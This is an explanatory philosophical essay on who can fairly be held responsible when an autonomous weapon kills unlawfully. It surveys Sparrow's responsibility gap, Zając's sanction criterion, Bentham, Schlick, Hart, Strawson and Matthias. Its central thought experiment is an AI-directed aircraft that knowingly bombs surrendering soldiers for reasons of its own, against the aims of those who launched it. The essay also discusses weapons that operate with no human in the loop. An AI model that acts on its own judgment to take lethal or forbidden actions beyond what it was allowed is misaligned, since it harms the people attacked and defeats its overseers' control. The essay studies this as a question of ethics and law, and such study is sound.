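# How much influence over an autonomous weapon a person must have to be fairly held responsible for what it does

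## What an autonomous weapon is and what holding someone responsible involves

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already have some, mostly for use against equipment such as radars and incoming rockets, and governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether to restrict them by treaty. Part of that discussion concerns blame. When a soldier kills someone unlawfully, investigators know to question the soldier first and then whoever gave the order. When an autonomous weapon has selected the victim, the person who launched it may not have wanted the death, foreseen it or had any way to stop it. People still expect someone to answer for the death, but it is hard to say how much influence over the weapon that person must have had for this to be fair.

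Much of the philosophical debate goes back to a case in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. They pose no immediate threat. Sparrow stipulates that there is no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine bombs the soldiers with full knowledge of what it is doing, for reasons of its own. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wanted to frighten the enemy troops watching, or to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would immediately be charged with a war crime.

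In a later variant of Sparrow's case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. These deaths result from an error, whereas in the original the machine recognised the surrender and chose to kill the soldiers anyway, as a criminal subordinate might. Engineers can test the drone in the variant, estimate how often it confuses a surrendering column with a fighting one, and tell the commander, who then takes a known risk by launching it. A human pilot who made the same honest mistake after reasonable checks would generally have a defence against a war-crimes charge, so it is not obvious that using a machine has allowed anyone to escape responsibility. In the original, better cameras would not have prevented the killings, and a human who did the same thing would clearly be culpable.

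### Weapons that select their own targets

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in detail but mostly agree on the essentials. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), found that most writers mean systems that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by a human operator.

Governments have arrived at a similar definition. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, has a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the experts provisionally agreed to cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human sets the parameters of the target beforehand. Under this definition, a weapon sent to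 attack any hostile radar in a certain valley is autonomous, but a missile that an operator aims at a particular radar is not. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed on the basic elements of a definition, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. In November they gave the experts two more years to draft an international instrument and, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

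People in the field often sort weapons by the human's place in a decision loop during an attack. When a human is *in* the loop, a person selects the target and approves each attack, as the crew of a remotely piloted drone does. When a human is *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. Oimann's example is Israel's Iron Dome, which detects incoming rockets and shells and destroys them in the air. When a human is *out of* the loop, nobody approves or stops the weapon's attacks after someone launches it. Oimann's example is the Kargu-2, a loitering drone (one that circles while it searches for a target). A United Nations panel reported that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator.

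Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop determines the last moment at which they could have prevented a death. For an in-the-loop weapon, that moment is the approval. For an on-the-loop weapon, it is the seconds in which an abort would have worked, and for an out-of-the-loop weapon, it is the launch. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) thinks the difference is large enough to justify a ban on out-of-the-loop weapons, but that some on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

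Still, these labels can overstate how much control a person has. A supervisor with half a second to abort an attack has little more control than one who has left the room. And a person who approves every attack may depend on a machine for everything he knows about the target. Sparrow describes research on a cockpit system that turns radar and other sensor data into moving icons, each marked as probable friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but he relies on a classification he has no time to check. Sparrow also expected armed forces to drop the approval step eventually, because combat is getting too fast for human reactions and an enemy can jam the link between weapon and overseer. Some participants in Oimann's survey object that the loop is too narrow a picture of human involvement, since people also design the weapon, set its rules of engagement and decide where to deploy it.

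In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes two weapons now in use that show what is left for humans to do. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition that homes in on radar. Before launch, humans decide that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. An operator can then send the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It orbits, searches for emissions, compares what it detects with the library and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack.

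Rafael's SPICE-250 leaves more to the machine. In one mode, it compares what its electro-optical seeker picks up with learned representations of target types that it carries on board. The user sets a policy in advance on whether it may attack secondary targets. The weapon matches features such as shape, which stand in for the features that matter in law, such as military use.

Sari divides the checking of a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit belongs to that class. With both weapons, humans do the legal classification ahead of time and the machine does the rest. The launching officer may therefore know for certain that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or (Sari's example) an ice-cream van.

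Neither weapon has reasons for killing in Sparrow's sense. The Harpy matches signals and does not weigh the burden of guarding prisoners. On Sari's description, it would presumably still hit a radar crew that raised a white flag beside a transmitting set. For now, then, the variant with the mistaken drone is the one armed forces are likely to encounter.

### What "responsible" can mean

The commander's order to launch that drone is one of the *causes* of the soldiers' deaths. So are the programmer's code and, perhaps, the haze that spoiled the camera image. Many people and things can have causal responsibility of this sort. Sparrow sets it aside and looks for someone with moral and legal responsibility.

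Moral responsibility comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The commander is *answerable* if others may fairly demand that she explain why she launched the drone, and perhaps that she apologise. She is *blameworthy* if she also acted wrongly and without excuse, for instance by launching the drone when she knew nobody had tested how it responds to surrendering troops. A careful commander who had bad luck could be answerable without being blameworthy.

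*Criminal liability* also requires a court to find that her conduct and state of mind fit a defined crime, and the court can then punish her. Criminal law generally deals with moral wrongs, as Oimann points out, but many moral wrongs are not crimes.

A *duty to compensate* can fall even on a party that did nothing blameworthy. A state owes compensation for violations of the laws of war by its armed forces, whether or not a court convicts any individual. Hardly anyone thinks it unfair that an insurer pays for a crash it could not have prevented, but it would be outrageous to imprison the insurer's staff for the crash. So the amount of influence required probably depends on the kind of responsibility. The closer that kind comes to condemnation and punishment, the more influence it seems fair to require.

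Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility. Under the *control condition*, a person is morally responsible only for what was, in some relevant sense, under her control. Under the *knowledge condition*, she is responsible only for what she knew of or should have known of. A person can meet one condition without meeting the other. A nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled vial controls the injection but does not know what is in it. A passenger in a truck with failed brakes may know exactly what is about to happen but be unable to prevent it.

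Most of the disagreement is about what "in some relevant sense" means. People readily blame a drunk driver who had no real control of the car when it crashed, because he had control earlier, when he drank and took the keys. (Some philosophers drop the control condition. They accept *moral luck*, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control.) An officer who launches an autonomous weapon resembles the driver in that any control she had came early. She controls whether the weapon flies, roughly where and for how long, but not which object it picks. Similarly, she can know that the weapon sometimes errs without knowing that it will err on this flight.

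These conditions make it possible to say exactly what people fear. There is a *responsibility gap* when three things hold:

1. A machine, or some other agent that can act on something like beliefs and aims but cannot itself bear moral responsibility, does something.
2. Nobody is responsible for it.
3. If a human being had done the same thing, that human being would be responsible for it.

The first clause excludes floods and landslides, which kill people but do not act. The third excludes cases in which a human would not have been responsible either. Sparrow's original surrender case easily meets the third clause. Whether the variant with the mistaken drone meets it depends on the kind of responsibility. A human pilot who made that mistake would have to answer for it, but he would be blameworthy only if he had been careless.

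Many harms from autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility. Oimann separates these easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator launches one to carry out an unlawful attack, that person is a criminal using the weapon as a tool. In the hard cases, people are killed unlawfully even though nobody intended it or was careless.

Oddly, animals satisfy the definition. A bear that kills a hiker acts, bears no responsibility, and does something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet few people feel it is a moral problem that no one can be held responsible. The three clauses therefore describe a gap without showing that it is bad, which takes a separate argument about what people are owed in war.

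### Who might answer, and why it matters

The people and bodies who could fill a gap had very different kinds of influence on the attack:

- The operator launches or supervises the weapon and may have had a few seconds in which to abort.
- The commander ordered its use, chose the area and the time, and ought to have known how often it goes wrong.
- The designer (really a crowd of programmers, engineers and managers) settled how the weapon tells targets from everything else, possibly years earlier and with no idea where it would fly.
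- Officials and political leaders approved and paid for the weapon, and decided what it was for. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, includes civilian superiors along with military ones and the weapon's creators.
- The state can pay compensation and change its policy, though nobody can put it in prison.
- The machine did the killing. The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines and stays with states, parties to the conflict and individuals.

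Sparrow concluded that neither the designer, nor the commander, nor the machine could justly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does.

He thinks this matters, first, because of what the living owe the dead. If nobody is prepared to answer for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, he argues, their killers treat them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The requirement to give reasons is hard to meet. The commander of the mistaken drone can explain why she launched it, but not why these particular men had to die, since she never decided that they should. In the original case, the reasons for killing them were the machine's.

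Sparrow's other argument is about enforcement. A rule against attacking soldiers who surrender will not restrain many people if prosecutors can never find anyone to charge. Maciek Zając adds in *Punishing Robots* that failing to hold war criminals accountable itself breaches the laws of war. Sparrow accepts that every war brings some deaths for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes that the typical result.

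Respect requires someone who can give the relatives a truthful account of the death, while enforcement requires someone whose behaviour the prospect of a trial could have changed. A payment from the state may help the family, but it does not provide a person of either kind.

An army that needs someone to hold responsible can simply rule that the commanding officer answers for whatever the weapon does, and Sparrow reported in 2007 that armed forces preferred this solution. But if the officer could not have made the weapon behave otherwise, punishing her is a second wrong, since she may have done her job properly. It also protects nobody, because the next officer to launch the same weapon will get the same result, however much she fears prison. *Punishing Robots* makes both objections, and Zając accordingly holds responsible only a person with enough influence over the weapon to restrain it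 out of fear of legal and moral sanction.

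## The proposal that the person must be able to restrain the weapon out of fear of punishment

Zając devotes only one sentence near the start of *Punishing Robots* to his condition that the person must be able to restrain the weapon out of fear of sanction, because most of the paper is about how an army might deter the machine itself. His only defence of the condition is that holding anyone else responsible would be unfair, unjust, unreasonable and ineffective.

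This condition, the *sanction criterion*, has three parts. First, the person must have some influence on the weapon, so that something she does or could do changes what it does. Second, she must be able to use that influence to restrain it. An operator who can send a drone to one valley or another has a good deal of influence over it, but if she cannot tell which valley holds the surrendering soldiers, she cannot steer it away from them. Third, the prospect of a court martial or disgrace must be able to move her to act. The threat of punishment protects the people the weapon might kill only if it frightens her, her fear leads her to act, and her action restrains the weapon.

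The sanctions can be informal. Zając says human deterrence relies on unpleasant experiences, including shame, guilt, self-contempt, regret and loneliness as well as physical pain. An officer who never expects a trial may still fear her comrades' contempt or feeling guilty. But Zając also agrees with Sparrow that holding someone responsible for war crimes means making them liable to punishment. The sanction criterion is therefore mainly a condition for punishing someone, not for requiring them to pay compensation or explain themselves.

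Zając's four adjectives amount to two complaints, that punishing a helpless operator is *unfair* and that it is *ineffective*. Showing that her punishment achieves something would answer the second complaint but not the first, however much good the punishment did. Like many people, Zając treats the two complaints as one because they usually apply to the same person.

### Bentham and Schlick on threats that cannot work

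Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, developed the complaint about effectiveness in *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, chapter 13 of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argues that all punishment is an evil in itself because it hurts someone, so a legislator should inflict it only where it promises to prevent a greater evil. He concludes that no one should be punished where punishment is groundless (the act did no harm on the whole), unprofitable (the punishment does more harm than it prevents), needless (something less harmful, such as instruction, would work as well) or inefficacious (it cannot prevent the harm).

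Most of the inefficacious cases have a counterpart among the people around an autonomous weapon. Bentham includes people whose bodies cannot follow their will, such as a man whose hand somebody else has tied down. An operator similarly cannot stop a weapon when enemy jamming blocks her abort command. Bentham also includes people who know what they are doing but not the circumstances that make it harmful. The law against attacking people who surrender cannot deter a commander who has no means of knowing that her drone mistakes raised arms for a firing position. Nor can punishment deter people who face a stronger threat if they obey the law, like a supervisor who believes that a missile will kill her whole crew if she stops a defensive gun. It also cannot influence people who acted before the rule existed, such as an officer whose army decides after the deaths that whoever launched the weapon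 must answer for them. Bentham's other cases are infants, the insane and the drunk.

Bentham thus derives both a knowledge condition and a control condition from one premise, that a useless threat is not worth the pain of carrying it out. He does not treat fairness as a separate consideration. In a footnote he discusses the usual reason for sparing infants and the insane, that they lack the free use of their will, and finds it relevant only as another way of saying that the threat could not have influenced them.

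Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, extended this reasoning from punishment to the meaning of responsibility. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that chapter 7 of Schlick's *Problems of Ethics* (1930) rejects revenge as a reason for punishment and treats punishment as education that shapes the motives of the offender and of anyone else who might do the same. On this view, the responsible person is "the one upon whom the motive must have acted". When a gunman forces a clerk to open a safe, people blame the gunman because they want to change his behaviour, not the clerk's.

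Whereas Bentham starts with an accused person and asks whether the threat could have influenced her, Schlick starts with the harm and looks for the person on whom a threat would have worked. With an autonomous weapon, that person could be far from the launch site, perhaps the engineer who decided how closely an object must match the target library, or the official who approved the weapon without a test on surrendering troops. But Schlick does not trace causes back indefinitely. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, quotes his reasons for ignoring a great-grandparent from whom an offender inherited bad tendencies: nobody can determine how much the ancestor contributed, and the ancestor is generally out of reach. A programmer who wrote a small piece of the targeting code ten years ago could make both points in her defence.

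Campbell, a Glasgow philosopher, thought that Schlick had misdescribed what people mean by moral responsibility. A beating may teach a dog not to steal chops, but nobody thinks the dog morally responsible for the theft. Historians often blame the dead, whom nobody can now influence. People may also want to penalize a sincere but muddle-headed citizen, without thinking him wicked, to discourage him from doing harm out of a sense of duty and at great personal sacrifice. Bonicalzi replies on Schlick's behalf that punishment need only be able *in principle* to influence the responsible person. Campbell had anticipated this reply and doubted that Schlick could accept it, because the point of the theory was control over future conduct.

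A commander who dies in the same battle can still meet the sanction criterion, because it concerns what she could have done at the time, and she may well have been able to restrain her drone. The dog is a harder case, because it has full control over whether it takes the chops, and fear can stop it. It presumably lacks an understanding of why it should not take them, and being able to restrain oneself out of fear does not provide that understanding.

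### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out a flaw in Bentham's argument in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, later a chapter of his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Bentham shows only that threatening certain people is useless. Punishing them may still be useful, because it may frighten others. Some criminals commit crimes in the hope that, if caught, they can pass the crime off as an accident or a fit of madness. A court that accepted no excuses might deter some of them. Bentham had reason to anticipate this objection, since he says in the chapter containing his argument that the most important purpose of punishment is the example it sets for others.

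Autonomous weapons would offer a tempting excuse for deliberate killing. A commander who wants a group of prisoners dead could send a badly tested drone to patrol around their camp and then blame the software. An army that convicted every launching officer, regardless of how much control the officer had, would remove that excuse, but it would also convict officers who had done nothing wrong. Zając calls it ineffective to punish a person without influence. He is right about the effect on that person, but the punishment may still deter others who hear of the case.

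Hart considers a defense of the utilitarian account by the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. Williams argued that courts can spare the insane without weakening deterrence, because scientific tests can identify them and a sane criminal cannot pass as one of them. The same argument might spare the operator with the jammed link. If the weapon's logs prove that her abort command failed, her acquittal gives other operators no reason to expect that they could escape punishment by lying. But if the recorder was broken that day, other operators could falsely plead jamming, so this reason for sparing her disappears, although she is just as innocent. Hart finds this kind of result paradoxical. The decision to punish would depend entirely on its effect on others, and the accused would have no claim of her own to a hearing about what she knew and could do. He thinks that excuses protect the individual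 against society's interest in deterrence, and that people would have reason to keep them even if they made the law's threats less effective.

Hart proposes to think of the criminal law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what the penalty for an act would be and then decide, rather than as Bentham's system of threats. He compares excuses to the rules about wills and contracts. A court will not enforce a will that someone signed at gunpoint, because it does not express her choice, and for a similar reason it should not impose a punishment that her choices did not bring about. Without excuses, Hart argues, nobody could predict whether they would go to jail, since accidentally bumping into a stranger might be enough. People's choices would have less effect on what happened to them, and those punished for accidents would not have had any satisfaction from the crime. An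 officer who must answer for whatever her weapon does, however careful she has been, is in roughly this position.

According to Nayfeld's *Criminal Responsibility*, Hart eventually held that courts may punish only people who broke the law, had certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. Nayfeld traces this rule to liberty and justice rather than utility, although Hart took a broadly utilitarian view of what punishment is for. Course notes from Pomona College explain that the two are compatible because Hart separated the purpose of punishment from its distribution. The purpose is a future good, such as less crime, but who may be punished depends on what each person did and whether she could have avoided it. An army may therefore set up courts martial to deter war crimes and still have no right to convict a particular operator just because her conviction would help deter them.

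Mayr (2014), in *Hart, Punishment and Excusing Conditions*, points out that Hart can defend excuses without relying on moral blame, by appealing to individual freedom and to people's power to shape what happens to them through their decisions. This defence supports Zając's complaint about fairness, though more narrowly than he may want. It explains what is wrong with imprisoning the helpless operator, but is less useful for explaining what is wrong if the dead soldiers' families merely blame her and nobody prosecutes.

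### Strawson on the wrong kind of reason

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) discusses blame and determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything people do. The philosophers Strawson called optimists thought that moral responsibility would survive if determinism were true. They usually justified blame and punishment as useful ways of regulating behaviour. An opponent in the essay answers that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices, and Strawson largely agrees.

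P. F. Strawson observes that when someone treads on another person's hand, it may hurt just as much whether it was an accident or an act of contempt, but only the contempt provokes real resentment. People care a great deal about the attitudes that others' actions show towards them. The widow of a soldier who died while surrendering may resent the commander who sent an untested drone to his position, because her husband's life counted for so little in that decision. Her resentment is not an attempt to make the commander more careful next time.

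Strawson contrasts such reactions with the *objective attitude*, in which one person sees another as something to manage, treat or train. Everyone can adopt this attitude for a while, and it is sometimes appropriate towards young children or the severely ill. But someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to another person cannot resent or forgive him, and can only pretend to reason with him. An army takes this attitude towards its own staff if it chooses the responsible officer only by whose fear of punishment would be most useful.

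Strawson also treats excuses differently from Bentham, who puts the tied hand and the disordered mind on the same list, as two ways for a threat to fail. For Strawson, "He was pushed" works by showing that the injury was compatible with proper regard for the victim, while "He's only a child" works by setting aside the ordinary demands that adults make of each other. On his account, the operator whose link is jammed is like the man who was pushed, because nothing is wrong with her as a moral agent and her frantic attempts to abort show that she cared about the soldiers.

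Strawson thinks that consequences matter. At the end of the essay he accepts that the optimist's view would be right if "radically" modified. He says that blame influences behaviour, and that finding that a particular practice fails to do so may be a good reason to change it. The mistake, in his view, is to treat blame only as a way of influencing people, when it also expresses people's feelings about how others have treated them.

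Some later philosophers have kept the forward-looking view but applied it to the practice of blame as a whole. Manuel Vargas, for example, defends the practice because it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. On this view, the widow can blame the commander without calculating what her blame will achieve. Bonicalzi also mentions Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom, who emphasise reconciliation, the security of society and the offender's return to it. Zając takes a similar position, citing Caruso in support of his own view that retribution is worth little once it no longer helps to deter.

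This answers the charge that blame is only a way of managing people, but it does not obviously protect the helpless operator. A practice that makes officers more careful overall might do so partly by condemning some who could not help what happened. A defender could reply that officers learn nothing about morality from seeing people blamed at random. That seems right about moral learning but is less convincing about fear, which random punishment can produce quite well.

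### Four people

An operator is supervising a loitering munition when it turns towards soldiers with their hands up. She presses the abort key and nothing happens. She is terrified of a court martial but has no influence over the weapon. Hart would excuse her because she had no opportunity to obey, and Bentham because no threat could have made the key work. Both might change their minds if she had noticed at the start of her shift that the link was down and had told nobody, since fear of punishment could have made her report it. Schlick, on Bonicalzi's account, cites the common view that a man who took a drug voluntarily is responsible for a crime he commits under its influence. Bentham, who focuses on the moment of the act, lists drunkenness among the cases where a threat is useless. Zając does not specify *when* the person must have had her influence, which matters a great deal because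 almost everyone connected with the weapon had some influence on it at some point.

Suppose a commander has a live video feed and a working abort key. He sees the soldiers surrender and lets the drone kill them, knowing that his government has promised never to prosecute him and not caring what anyone thinks of him. He is responsible, because he had every opportunity to spare the soldiers, and on Strawson's view he is about as clear a target for blame as there could be. Yet fear of sanction, legal or moral, could not have led him to abort, so Zając's wording wrongly excuses him if it requires a sanction that really could have moved him. A threat that nobody will carry out restrains nobody, but the remedy is for the government to withdraw its promise. Bentham says that the displeasure of the public or of foreign powers can make a punishment do more harm than good, but he does not suggest that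 the offender did nothing wrong. Similarly, Zając cites the immunity the Allies gave Emperor Hirohito after the Second World War to show that peace can matter more than retribution. He does not suggest that immunity made anyone less responsible.

The case of a commander whose only choice is whether to launch is much harder, and *Punishing Robots* supports two different answers. Zając compares a primitive robot ordered to shoot every human in a house to a grenade, and writes that the commander who uses it bears full blame for all the consequences. Nobody can call back a grenade, so the lack of an abort key cannot be enough to excuse a commander. Yet Zając also accepts Sparrow's claim that the commander of a genuinely autonomous weapon does not control it well enough to answer for it. The difference presumably lies in what each commander can foresee. Someone who throws a grenade into a room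 has more or less decided who will be hurt, whereas someone who launches an autonomous drone has decided only that it will search for targets.

Fear of punishment could still lead her to demand more tests, choose a less populated area or decide not to launch the drone. The argument that fear of prison won't change the result of the next launch applies only to officers who go ahead and launch. The possible deterrent effect is therefore a fair reason to hold her responsible, although fear might also stop a commander from launching a drone that would have saved lives.

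It is less clear whether punishing the commander would be fair. If the army announced the rule in advance and she was free to refuse, she had a chance to avoid punishment, as Hart requires. If she launched under orders, with prison as the penalty for refusal, she faced the kind of opposing threat that Bentham describes. Even if she chose freely, whether she is punished depends a good deal on luck. Suppose that the drone wrongly attacks surrendering troops on one flight in 500, and that 500 equally careful commanders each launch it once. On average, one of them would go to prison for doing the same thing as the others. Hart notes that English and American law allows something similar for minor offences. A dealer who sells adulterated milk may be guilty despite taking proper care, but the penalty is usually a fine.

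The last person is a lieutenant who was on duty at headquarters when another unit's drone killed the soldiers. He had no influence over it and did not know it was flying. The army convicts him anyway and publicizes the conviction widely, and its other officers begin to check their weapons more carefully. His punishment is effective but plainly unjust. Zając would want to exclude him but, since the punishment works, can do so only on grounds of fairness.

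A utilitarian might answer that punishing a scapegoat does not deter others very well. Other officers will learn to be careful only if they think care would have saved the lieutenant from punishment. If they know he was helpless, they will conclude that they could be punished whatever they do, and the sensible response is to stay off the duty roster or tamper with the logs. This is partly right, but it protects the lieutenant only as long as his colleagues know he was helpless, and an army willing to convict him would probably also be willing to lie to them about that.

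### Whether the person has to be afraid

The commander with immunity shows that the proposal is wrong to refer to fear. Taken literally, it would excuse anyone who was not afraid, including the brave and the callous. It also fits badly with how people behave. Hart remarks that most people obey the law without weighing the cost of disobedience, and usually not out of fear. Penalties matter to them mainly as an assurance that the antisocial minority will have to obey too. An officer who aborts an attack because she thinks it wrong to kill prisoners is hardly less capable of responsibility than one who aborts because she fears prison.

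The proposal might require only that a threat of punishment would have stopped the person, even if she was not actually afraid. But if the threat in question is the existing one, this would excuse every convicted criminal, since it failed to stop any of them. Glanville Williams noted that, for a determinist, any impulse a person did not resist was irresistible in the circumstances, so every crime results from an irresistible impulse. A larger threat might have stopped them, but a fanatical commander might willingly be executed for the chance to kill a few more enemy soldiers, and nobody would consider him less blameworthy for that.

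A more plausible requirement is that the person have the capacity to recognize a reason against the attack, whether the penalty or the lives of the soldiers, and to act on it, even if she does not. A small child or someone in a psychotic state may lack this capacity. The fanatic and the commander with immunity have it but ignore the reasons against attacking. This requirement is very close to Hart's rule about capacities and fair opportunity, and it makes fear just one of several motives on which a person might act.

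With that change, Zając's condition is a reasonable necessary condition for punishing someone for the deaths, and probably for blaming her for them. He doesn't claim that it is sufficient, and it isn't, because a person can meet it without being to blame. A technician at a nearby base might have been able to jam the drone's link, and might have done so if threatened, but he had no duty to watch the drone and no idea that anything was wrong. A supervisor with a working abort key may reasonably have believed that the soldiers on her screen were attacking.

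How much influence is "sufficient" remains open, because the ability to restrain a weapon comes in degrees. Suppose an operator sees the soldiers surrender but does not press the abort key. If the key works nine times out of ten, it seems fair to hold her responsible for their deaths. If it works one time in a hundred, a court could fairly punish her for not trying, but the soldiers would almost certainly have died even if she had pressed it. Neither Hart's fair opportunity nor Zając's fear of sanction determines how reliable the key must be, between these two figures, for her to be responsible for the deaths.

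## The argument that nobody has enough influence

A jammed radio link or a broken abort key can leave an operator with too little influence over a weapon, but engineers can fix both. Sparrow thinks that some weapons would create a problem nobody could fix. Once a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, no one connected with it has enough influence to answer for its choices, so armies should not use it. The argument has four premises:

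1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the people it kills.
2. It is unjust to hold the designers of a truly autonomous weapon responsible for its choices, because they can neither predict nor control them.
3. It is unjust to hold the commander responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
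4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.

In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) calls this argument one of the most popular in-principle arguments against autonomous weapons, meaning one that would apply no matter how well the weapons worked.

Sparrow also uses the first premise to explain what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. The usual complaint is that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Sparrow adds that when a mine kills someone, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding that that person should die. He supports the fourth premise by arguing that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which he doubts machines will ever have.

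The conclusion follows only if there are no other candidates for responsibility. Sparrow does not discuss the minister who approved the weapon or the officials who bought it. He could reply that they are even further from the choice of target than the commander is. That is true, but they decided to own such weapons, and no machine took part in that decision.

### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) had already made a similar case about designers in *The responsibility gap*, mostly with civilian examples. He coined the term *responsibility gap*.

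He says the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, which lets the operator control it, and responsibility passes to the operator along with control. If a man burns down his house with a candle, people blame him. If the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects to have to control an exploding candle.

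Matthias then imagines a vehicle exploring Mars. A technician steers it from Earth, but radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and the public bears the cost. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to judge similar-looking ground later. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars, long after the programming was finished.

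Losing a vehicle is not very serious, but Matthias expects the same pattern where machines can hurt people, for example when a program wrongly diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area with no pathologist to check it. He describes programmers losing control in stages. In a traditional program, they write each instruction and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so programmers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. With reinforcement learning, the system keeps learning by trial and error while in use. Its designers cannot remove all its errors, because it learns by making them. The influence of the machine's surroundings grows as that of its designers shrinks.

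The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. If an army freezes a weapon's software before testing it, engineers can estimate how often it makes mistakes, even if they cannot explain a particular one. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, saying that even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against error and so does not answer the question of responsibility. But a guarantee does not seem necessary for responsibility. People who take risks with others' lives rarely have one, and they are often responsible for taking the risk because they know the odds. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a learning elevator without advertising its dangers.

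Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite practical conclusions. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morality and law to them. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) later proposed five criteria for ascribing purely legal responsibility to such machines. Sparrow wants armies not to use autonomous weapons.

### Why the commander is not like an artillery officer

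Sparrow would blame negligent designers, but he gives careful ones two defences. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case an army that uses it anyway has accepted the risk. This defence leaves no gap, since it only moves the responsibility to the army. Second, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. But parents stop being responsible in large part because their grown children can answer for themselves, which a weapon cannot do.

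The remaining candidate is the commander, whom Sparrow compares to an officer ordering long-range artillery fire. The officer knows that some shells will land off target, and if one kills people she did not mean to hit, she is still responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts that the same holds for a commander who uses an autonomous weapon, if the weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict. In 2007 he thought existing weapons were still of this kind.

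Sparrow thinks the new feature of autonomous weapons is that they choose, unlike a shell that drifts in the wind. He denies that unpredictability makes them autonomous. If it did, armies could trust a weapon less the more autonomous it was, yet they buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the intended targets more reliably than "dumb" ones. A truly autonomous weapon *could* pick the wrong target even if it hardly ever does, although Sparrow admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious".

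Suppose that one shell in 50 kills somebody the officer did not mean to hit, while a truly autonomous drone attacks the wrong people on one flight in 500. If we judge influence by how reliably her orders produce the result she wants, she has far more influence over the drone than over the gun. Yet Sparrow's argument has the odd consequence that she is responsible for the stray shell but not for the drone's mistake. He must therefore be separating the two cases by whether something else made the decision, not by her degree of influence.

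### Whether "influence but not determine" marks a threshold

An officer's orders do not determine where a shell lands, because wind and barrel wear also affect it. Orders do not determine what soldiers do either. A captain can order a sergeant to guard prisoners, and the sergeant can shoot them instead. So autonomous weapons are like guns and soldiers in that a commander's orders influence what they do without determining it.

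Sparrow can answer that the sergeant is responsible for shooting the prisoners, so there is no responsibility gap. This is right, but it changes the argument. The captain may have no more influence over the sergeant than over a drone, and the difference between the two cases is that the sergeant can stand trial.

Sparrow connects the two points with the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, objects that if acting autonomously requires acting wholly for one's own ends, no soldier has ever done so, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. He also thinks that commanders and soldiers share responsibility. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old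 sister. Beforehand, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a mental health screening form, he listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. His superiors left him on duty. Schieman blames them as well as Green, and blaming them does not make Green less guilty.

Sparrow concedes in a footnote that his principle is an oversimplification, because other people can share responsibility for an act by assisting in it or by creating the circumstances. He still thinks that an autonomous agent's actions are its own, and that this stops responsibility from passing to others. The Green case doesn't entirely refute him, since Green's superiors had plenty of warning. If a soldier with a spotless record suddenly murders a family, people usually blame the soldier rather than a careful commander. If a thoroughly tested drone does the same thing, the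 commander seems just as innocent, but there is no soldier to blame.

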